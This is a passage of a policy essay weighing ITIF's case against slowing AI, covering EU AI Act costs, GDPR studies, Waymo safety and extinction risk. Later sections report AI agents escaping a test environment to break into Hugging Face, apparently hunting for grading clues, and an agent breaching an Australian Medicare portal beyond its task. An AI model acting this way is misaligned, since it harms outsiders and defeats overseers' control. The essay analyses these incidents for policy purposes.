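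The €31 billion figure seems to have resurfaced in March 2026 in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. The headline gives the figure without a source or a period. The text also mentions a 20 percent fall in AI investment and a loss of up to 40 percent of a small firm's profits. Both match the Center's numbers, but the article doesn't list the Center's report among its references.

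The figure is probably the Center's own estimate, and in any case it isn't independent support for that estimate. DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate, further down the article, is €3.3 billion a year, or €16.5 billion over five years. That is about half the Center's forecast of €31 billion, but over five times the figure that follows from CEPS's 10 percent.

Bonefeld-Dahl also describes a project that was abandoned before the rules took effect. Animals kept setting off a factory's safety barriers and stopping production at night, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects. It dropped the project after reading the Act's requirements for documentation, testing and monitoring. This is a real loss, and an estimate of compliance costs would miss it because an abandoned project has none. But a camera that mistakes a worker for an animal could get someone hurt. Judging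 whether the restriction was a mistake would require knowing how often the camera was wrong.

### What happened after GDPR

The 2019 report did cite some observed results of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over their personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. ITIF claimed that GDPR had reduced investment in European technology startups and cut the market share of small online advertising firms by 30 percent. Both claims relied on very early data, because GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, less than nine months before the report came out.

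The investment claim comes from *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* by Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018). They studied venture deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. They measured how European deals changed after GDPR and subtracted the change in American deals, to remove the effect of anything that affected both places. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell 17.6 percent and the average deal shrank 39.6 percent. The two regions had followed similar trends before May 2018, which makes the comparison more believable. The size of the effect is less certain, because they estimated a fall in deals of about 9 percent with another statistical model.

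ITIF (2018) reported that venture capital for EU technology firms had fallen by more than 50 percent. It seems to have combined two results from Jia and colleagues, a 17.6 percent fall in the number of deals and a 39.6 percent fall in their average size, which together would leave just under half the money. But Jia and colleagues also estimated the total directly, and one of their models gave a fall of 26.5 percent.

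These falls are also relative to the United States, so they don't directly measure how much investment Europe lost. If investors moved ten deals from Berlin to Boston, Europe would lose ten deals, but the gap between Europe and the United States would widen by twenty. Jia and colleagues warned about this, and added that lower investment isn't always bad for society, since some of the unfunded startups might have done harm.

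Their later work covers a longer period and still finds an effect. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found 26.1 percent fewer monthly deals in the EU than expected from the American trend. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so a shift of money to the United States is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The fall was about 31 percent for startups that depended more on data, as one would expect if GDPR was the cause. Some of the effect faded after six months.

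Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, separated investors by where they were based. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent in number and 13.2 percent in value. The falls for European investors were smaller, 13.0 and 4.5 percent, and could have been due to chance. ITIF (2025) publicised the 13 percent fall in value for American investors. This figure measures something different from the "more than 50 percent" of 2018, but it is much safer to quote because it comes from six years of data instead of fifteen months.

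The claim about advertising firms is weaker. It is based on a study by Cliqz and Ghostery, two makers of anti-tracking tools, which counted how often advertisers' tracking software appeared on web pages in April and July 2018. According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google the main beneficiary of GDPR, ad tracking study finds* (2018), smaller trackers lost between 18 and 31 percent of their reach, while Facebook lost almost 7 percent and Google gained 1 percent. Ghostery's *GDPR* defines reach as the share of page loads on which a tracker appears. The companies used reach as a stand-in for market share and did not measure sales. ITIF took a number near the top of the range and applied it to small firms in general.

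Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites through 2018, visiting each as a French user would. A week after GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market had become 17 percent more concentrated, mostly in favour of Google and Facebook. Overall, both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, but sites' use of advertising suppliers, which fell by 24 percent at first, was still down 6 percent in December.

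ITIF was right that GDPR helped the largest companies, at least for a while. Websites later went back to their old suppliers, but the reason is unclear because regulators fined nobody in this industry for more than two years. Websites may have found the law inexpensive to comply with, or they may have noticed that they could ignore it. In the second case, the figures underestimate what the law would cost if regulators enforced it.

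The wider research mostly supports ITIF on costs to business. Johnson's 2023 review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that most studies reported harm to firms, with more mixed results for innovation. One study found that profit margins in data-intensive industries fell by 1.9 percent. Benefits are harder to measure and fewer economists have tried. A study of venture deals, for example, does not measure them. Polish students in one survey valued four GDPR rights at €6.50 per person per month. HEC Paris' *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* describes research by Klaus Miller, who found that online tracking continued to grow but that EU sites used about a fifth fewer trackers, with the largest cuts among the most invasive.

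### Whether a privacy law can stand in for AI rules

People who cite the GDPR studies don't always mention that the studies are about privacy. In *Regulating AI*, an essay that shares much of ITIF's outlook, the Harvard economist Jason Furman writes that Europe's more extensive AI rules have slowed progress there. His evidence is Jia, Jin and Wagman's study of venture investment under the GDPR, whose data end before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

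There are reasons to expect a similar effect from the AI Act. Many AI companies need personal data, so GDPR already regulates them. Jia and colleagues attribute part of the fall to startups' uncertainty about what regulators and courts would accept. The AI Act also relies on broad standards, and Meyers thinks it could repeat one of GDPR's main failures, in which national authorities interpreted the same law differently.

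But GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to certain uses. The GDPR results are therefore good evidence that a broad, uncertain law with large fines can reduce investment, but they are a poor basis for estimating the effect of a narrower law. Meyers adds that regulation seems to explain much less of Europe's slow growth than other factors.

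### Driverless cars and the cost of delay

The case for speed is easier to test with driverless cars, because governments already count the harm they might prevent. The 2019 report contrasts New York, which required police escorts and saw very little testing, with California, which required a driver behind the wheel from 2014 and began to allow cars without one in 2018, as the technology improved. ITIF calls California's approach more logical.

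California's approach is also precautionary, though. Companies need a permit to test, and further permission to remove the driver. ITIF elsewhere condemns this kind of rule as "Mother may I?" regulation, but it seems to like that California loosened its restrictions as evidence came in. It makes a similar point about Washington, D.C., which required a licensed driver in the front seat. ITIF concedes that this might have been reasonable for the cars of the time, but objects that the law fixed the requirement in place and shut out disabled people who can't drive.

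The contrast between the two states is only suggestive. Many of the companies that build these cars are based in California, so it would probably have had more testing than New York even under identical rules. ITIF gives no figures for the miles companies drove in either state or the cost of the escorts.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has much stronger evidence on the safety of its cars. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, compared with 7.1 million in the earlier Waymo analysis that Furman cites. It found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company has an interest in the result, and the comparison depends on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and traffic. But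 the gap is large enough that moderate errors in the comparison wouldn't remove it.

If these figures are right, delay leads to more injuries. Over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have had about 18. A rule that kept the cars off the road for the year in which they would have driven that distance would have allowed the other 82 crashes, assuming the passengers would otherwise have gone by ordinary car and not by train. This is the strongest example in ITIF's favour, because a mistaken restriction would hurt the same people the regulator wants to protect.

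The harm from an earlier delay is harder to estimate. The 82 percent figure is for cars that had years of testing behind them, and cars released in 2018 without that testing might have done much worse. A good average also doesn't mean that the cars are safe in every setting. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, according to Fortune. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

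California took a precaution by acting before anyone was injured, but it was responding to something the cars had done, not to a hypothetical fear. The state also let the cars keep driving on city streets, where most of the evidence for their safety comes from. Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week across the country. Banning all of Waymo's cars would have given up far more of the safety benefit.

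Waymo's record can't show whether California's permits helped or hindered. The staged approach may have made the cars safer by forcing the company to find faults while a driver was there to correct them. Or Waymo might have done the same testing without permits and reached the public sooner. Its figures also leave out rivals with worse cars, which a permit system is partly meant to keep off the road. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare several companies across states with different permit rules, counting both crashes and the months each company spent waiting for permission.

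## Catastrophic risk from advanced AI: what counts as evidence

There are no past cases from which to estimate the risk that advanced AI will wipe out humanity, whereas Waymo can count crashes to estimate the risk from its cars. Much of the argument about slowing AI down is about what to conclude from this lack of cases.

### From "completely wrong" to "serious attention"

In 2019 ITIF treated the question of whether AI threatens civilisation as settled. Castro and McLaughlin called Elon Musk "completely wrong" about the threat. They quoted a robotics executive, Max Versace, who thought a scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films, as to accidentally build a space station out of Legos.

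ITIF's Hodan Omaar was more careful at a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023. Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, described three ways in which AI far beyond human ability might destroy humanity: an accident with a system whose goals conflict with human values, misuse by a hostile state or terrorist group, and disruption of the balance that deters nuclear war. Omaar compared these fears to the worry that CERN's particle collider would create a black hole. But because experts disagreed about AI and policymakers could not know who was right, Omaar concluded that policymakers would have to "contend with the potential risks". Omaar proposed an institute to work out how to recognise artificial general intelligence (AGI), watch for it, and plan a response. By contrast, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told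 the same forum that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*).

Castro has since opposed two attempts to ban superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. According to ITIF, he argued in December 2025 that such bans rest on "speculation, not evidence" and recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, Castro responded in an ITIF statement that AI's benefits were already tangible while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". Yet his 2026 piece *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?* includes AI going rogue among the risks that "deserve serious attention".

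ITIF's tone has changed a great deal since 2019, and its policy somewhat less. It now wants governments to fund tests and research that would be pointless if fears of catastrophe were baseless, but it still opposes holding back development.

### Castro's case against a slowdown

Castro gave his fullest defence of that position on 16 September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic. Coxon warned that the people building advanced AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what its designers intend, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent.

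In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Castro replies that no data support that number. He argues that extinction would require a long chain of events, only parts of which have occurred, and only in controlled settings. He adds that earlier fears of technological catastrophe came to nothing, and that more capable AI could make AI safer by helping researchers find weaknesses and test safeguards. He wants governments and companies to test for dangerous abilities, contain and monitor their models, strengthen cybersecurity and study how AI systems work, without slowing progress.

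### A probability nobody can calculate

Castro is right that Hubinger's 10 percent is a judgement and not a measurement. No AI has ever tried to exterminate humanity, so there is no record from which to estimate how often one would succeed. But the lack of a record makes a low estimate, such as 0.1 percent, just as hard to justify.

In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) distinguish risk, where people can estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, from uncertainty, where they can't reliably estimate one or both. Extinction from AI is a case of uncertainty. They add that policymakers who wait for conclusive data may get it too late to prevent the harm.

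The philosopher Huw Price goes further, arguing in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He therefore places the heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss a risk of extinction. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

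With eight billion people alive, even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, a hundredth of Hubinger's figure, means eight million expected deaths. The dispute over 10 percent therefore matters less than it seems to. Castro would have to show that the probability is tiny, not just that 10 percent is too high.

Price's rule is about when to take a risk seriously, though, and Castro's programme of testing and research arguably takes this one seriously already. The case for a slowdown also depends on how much it would reduce the risk. If a year's delay cut the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 0.09 percent, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. The delay would still be a mistake if slower medical research caused more deaths than that. Nobody knows how many lives a delay would save or how many deaths it would cause.

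Some scholars try to avoid this comparison by treating extinction as an infinite loss. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) reply that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its potential benefits could be just as "infinite".

### Whether the links are independent

Castro lists five conditions for catastrophe: an AI system must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain enough autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and overcome any remaining obstacles. He doesn't assign probabilities to them, but requiring all five makes the outcome sound unlikely, because multiplying probabilities produces a smaller number. How much smaller depends on the probabilities, and the ones in this table are invented.

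| Probability of each link | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 20% each | 0.03% |
| 50% each | 3% |
| 63% each | 10% |
| 50% for each of the first two, then 80% for each of the other three | 13% |

The last row is there because the links aren't independent, so we can learn very little about the overall risk by counting them. A system far more capable than people, with goals that conflicted with theirs, would probably find it easier to gain resources and avoid detection. Dependence can also work in Castro's favour, because an early failure that everyone notices might lead companies to improve containment, which would make the later links less likely.

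The chain also covers only accidents, the first of Omaar's three routes. A terrorist group that used AI to design a pathogen would already have a hostile goal, so the AI wouldn't need one. Misuse has its own obstacles, but its probability, whatever it is, adds to the probability of an accident.

### Grey goo, colliders and Challenger

Castro's historical examples are "grey goo", a scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the world, and the fear that the collider would create a black hole. Neither is much like AI. Nobody built the nanomachines, so nobody could test whether they were harmless. Physicists could answer the collider fear with data because cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years, but AI has no equivalent natural experiment.

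Two false alarms are also an unfair sample of warnings, and the analogies in the 2019 report have the same problem. Price's counterexample is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which made parts of its booster rockets, warned managers about the rubber seals six months before the launch. The day before the launch in January 1986, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

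The Challenger engineers had designed the system they were worried about and could name the part that would fail. People who fear extinction from AI can't be nearly so specific. But no historical list of warnings could ever show a warning of human extinction to be right, because nobody would be left to add it.

### Whether better AI is safer AI

Castro's point about safety tools is stronger. A more capable model can find flaws in software before criminals do, and researchers can use it to test other models. According to ITIF, in May 2026 he called the cyber threat from advanced AI "real" but said the only solution was for companies to defend themselves with AI.

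Castro also writes that the evidence doesn't establish that growing capability "inevitably makes AI harder to control". Most arguments for a slowdown require only that danger grow faster than safeguards for a while, and he has no measurements of which is growing faster. A slower pace would delay some safety tools, but it would also give researchers longer to use the ones they have.

He adds that the technology is still immature, since driverless cars work only under defined conditions and household robots remain limited. This is a fair point about physical work, but it is less reassuring about software, because an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) doesn't need robotic hardware to break into a computer.

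### The agents that got out

Castro wrote that researchers had documented unexpected behaviour by AI agents "in controlled environments", but this was already out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included an unreleased prototype, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency. The models escaped from their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking for clues to how OpenAI was grading them. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier that year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

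The Australian case became public eight days after Castro's essay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from government documents. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything.

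These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. The Hugging Face break-in was fairly foreseeable, since OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The Medicare breach was harder to predict, because the task was ordinary research. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent had climbed a fence that was not particularly high, and that nobody had asked it to.

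They are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get test scores and spending data, and nothing suggests they were trying to hurt anyone. Still, in the Medicare case, an agent did something its developer didn't want, gained access nobody had given it, and apparently went unnoticed for weeks. Those are small, real-world versions of three of Castro's five links.

How much these incidents should raise someone's estimate of the risk depends on the estimate they started with. Suppose such incidents are twice as likely if AI will eventually escape human control as if it won't. Someone who began at 1 percent should then move to about 2 percent, and someone who began at 10 percent to about 18, so both have reason to worry more but still disagree. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an AI evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50%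 of the way" to an AI takeover. Her figure describes how far the agents got, and the remaining steps could be far harder.

### Who pays when the developer's own agent does the damage

ITIF's algorithmic accountability proposal would make the operator of a system liable rather than its developer. In these incidents OpenAI was both, so a regulator could hold it responsible without changing the principle much. But ITIF designed the proposal for deployed systems that injure consumers. Hugging Face and the Australian government weren't customers of these agents, and OpenAI had not deployed them in the ordinary sense. To cover these incidents, the proposal would have to apply to anyone who runs a model, even in a test, and protect any outsider the model harms.

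Australia's security agencies did not detect the breach before OpenAI reported it, so without that report nobody could have held the company liable. Australia now plans to create an AI safety regulator and make reporting of AI breaches compulsory, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). OpenAI reported the July incident to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. LawAI also cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

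Developers might also face criminal charges. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, though intent could be hard to prove because no one gave an instruction to break in. These legal remedies would not help with extinction, because no one would be left to bring a case.

### Whether the nuclear exception covers frontier AI

ITIF bases its exception for nuclear power on how bad a mistake could be, not on how likely it is. Castro holds people who fear AI to a higher standard, asking for evidence that the whole chain of events leading to catastrophe will happen. He could defend the difference by pointing out that engineers know how reactors melt down and that some have. But if the exception covers only kinds of disaster that have already happened, it has little to do with precaution.

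Winter and Bullock distinguish nuclear power from nuclear weapons when they compare AI to nuclear technology. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But they also think that nobody sensible would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, and that AI might come to have military uses as important as those of nuclear fission.

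By ITIF's own reasoning, the exception should probably cover frontier AI, at least models that can carry out serious cyberattacks or help design biological weapons. But the strong form of precaution is a poor way to apply it. Nobody can prove a general-purpose model harmless, so requiring proof would amount to a ban, as Winter and Bullock say of the strictest version. A narrower rule could require a developer to show that its test environment is isolated and that someone is monitoring it before testing a model's hacking ability. A competent company could meet that requirement. Castro already recommends better containment and monitoring, so he would mainly disagree about whether to make them compulsory.

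### Vetting, pacing and preparing

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, want rules of roughly this kind, with policymakers overseeing the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. They regard talk of extinction as a distraction and base their case on harm that has already happened, not on Hubinger's 10 percent, so ITIF ought to find it easier to accept. They concede that a powerful enough model might escape from even the best test environment.

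Third Way, a centre-left think tank, would place the main check later. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) proposes that no frontier model should reach the American public until reviewers have judged it safe. The reviewers could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that now tests models voluntarily on a $15 million budget, or government-licensed private auditors. Sexton acknowledges that federal agencies can take years over decisions while new models arrive every few months, that a president could abuse the power to block a release, and that auditors paid by AI companies might approve everything.

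A check at release would not have stopped the agents that reached Hugging Face or Medicare, although Sexton also wants evaluations during development. He argues persuasively that government already has the veto that critics fear vetting would create. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export order that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. A company might well prefer a slow review with published rules to such an order. Sexton would also give the defenders of critical infrastructure access to new models first, so a short delay for everyone else would serve the defensive use of AI that Castro favours.

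Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk expressed support for slowing down. MacCarthy and Beier explain that goodwill is unlikely to be enough, because a company that slows down alone may lose permanently to one that doesn't, so each keeps going despite the danger. Castro objects that these leaders have been issuing such warnings for years, which is true but doesn't make the warnings less accurate. The leaders' commercial interests are a better reason to treat their warnings with caution. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the pseudonymous engineer prof serious (2026) wonders whether accepting restrictions might suit established companies by making it harder for newcomers to compete.

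The same engineer argues that restrictions justified by uncertainty prevent the experiments needed to reduce that uncertainty. Castro could use this argument, which is a serious objection to a ban on training more capable models. It is much weaker against rules for containing tests, since researchers would still run the tests.

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course in which governments avoid overregulating now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate later, by hiring experts, setting up secure testing, and getting the information and legal powers they would need. They want to start early because building such institutions takes years. They argue that the stakes are high enough to justify the spending even if it had a 95 percent chance of being wasted. Castro also wants Congress to strengthen federal safety work, so ITIF could accept much of this proposal. Sexton gives a figure for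 one part of it, at least $100 million a year for CAISI.

It is hard to know when to stop preparing and act. Winter and Bullock would regulate once the need became clear, but people can disagree about whether the Medicare breach made it clear. Régis and colleagues suggest reducing society's vulnerability instead of trying to predict each harm. Australia did some of this when it closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. But this kind of resilience relies on recovering after something goes wrong, so it protects better against hacking than against extinction.

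### Whether China would stop

ITIF also argues that China would carry on despite an American ban, so the United States would lose its lead in an important technology and the danger would remain. Winter and Bullock, too, doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the long-term risk, because research would continue in authoritarian states.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticizes the related idea that countries should give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last, because software and methods spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A country that drops its safeguards therefore gains a brief advantage but creates lasting dangers, including easier cyberattacks and wider access to biological weapons. If every country does this, all become less secure.

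The shrinking gap can support either side. If the American lead is only a few months, it is too small to justify giving up safety rules, but a pause of a few months could also be enough to lose it. ITIF's objection would be weaker than it looks if Chinese companies learn largely from American models, because a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. If they would make the same advances alone, the objection would be about as strong as ITIF believes.

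Abiri and ITIF are also discussing different policies. A ban on superintelligence would stop a whole line of research, while a rule about isolating hacking tests might delay a company by a few weeks. China's refusal to stop is a strong argument against a US-only ban but a weak one against the testing rule. The argument also assumes that Chinese leaders would see AI only as a prize. If they came to believe that it might kill their own population, they would have a reason to slow down even if they didn't trust Washington, though they would still need a way to check that American companies had slowed down too.
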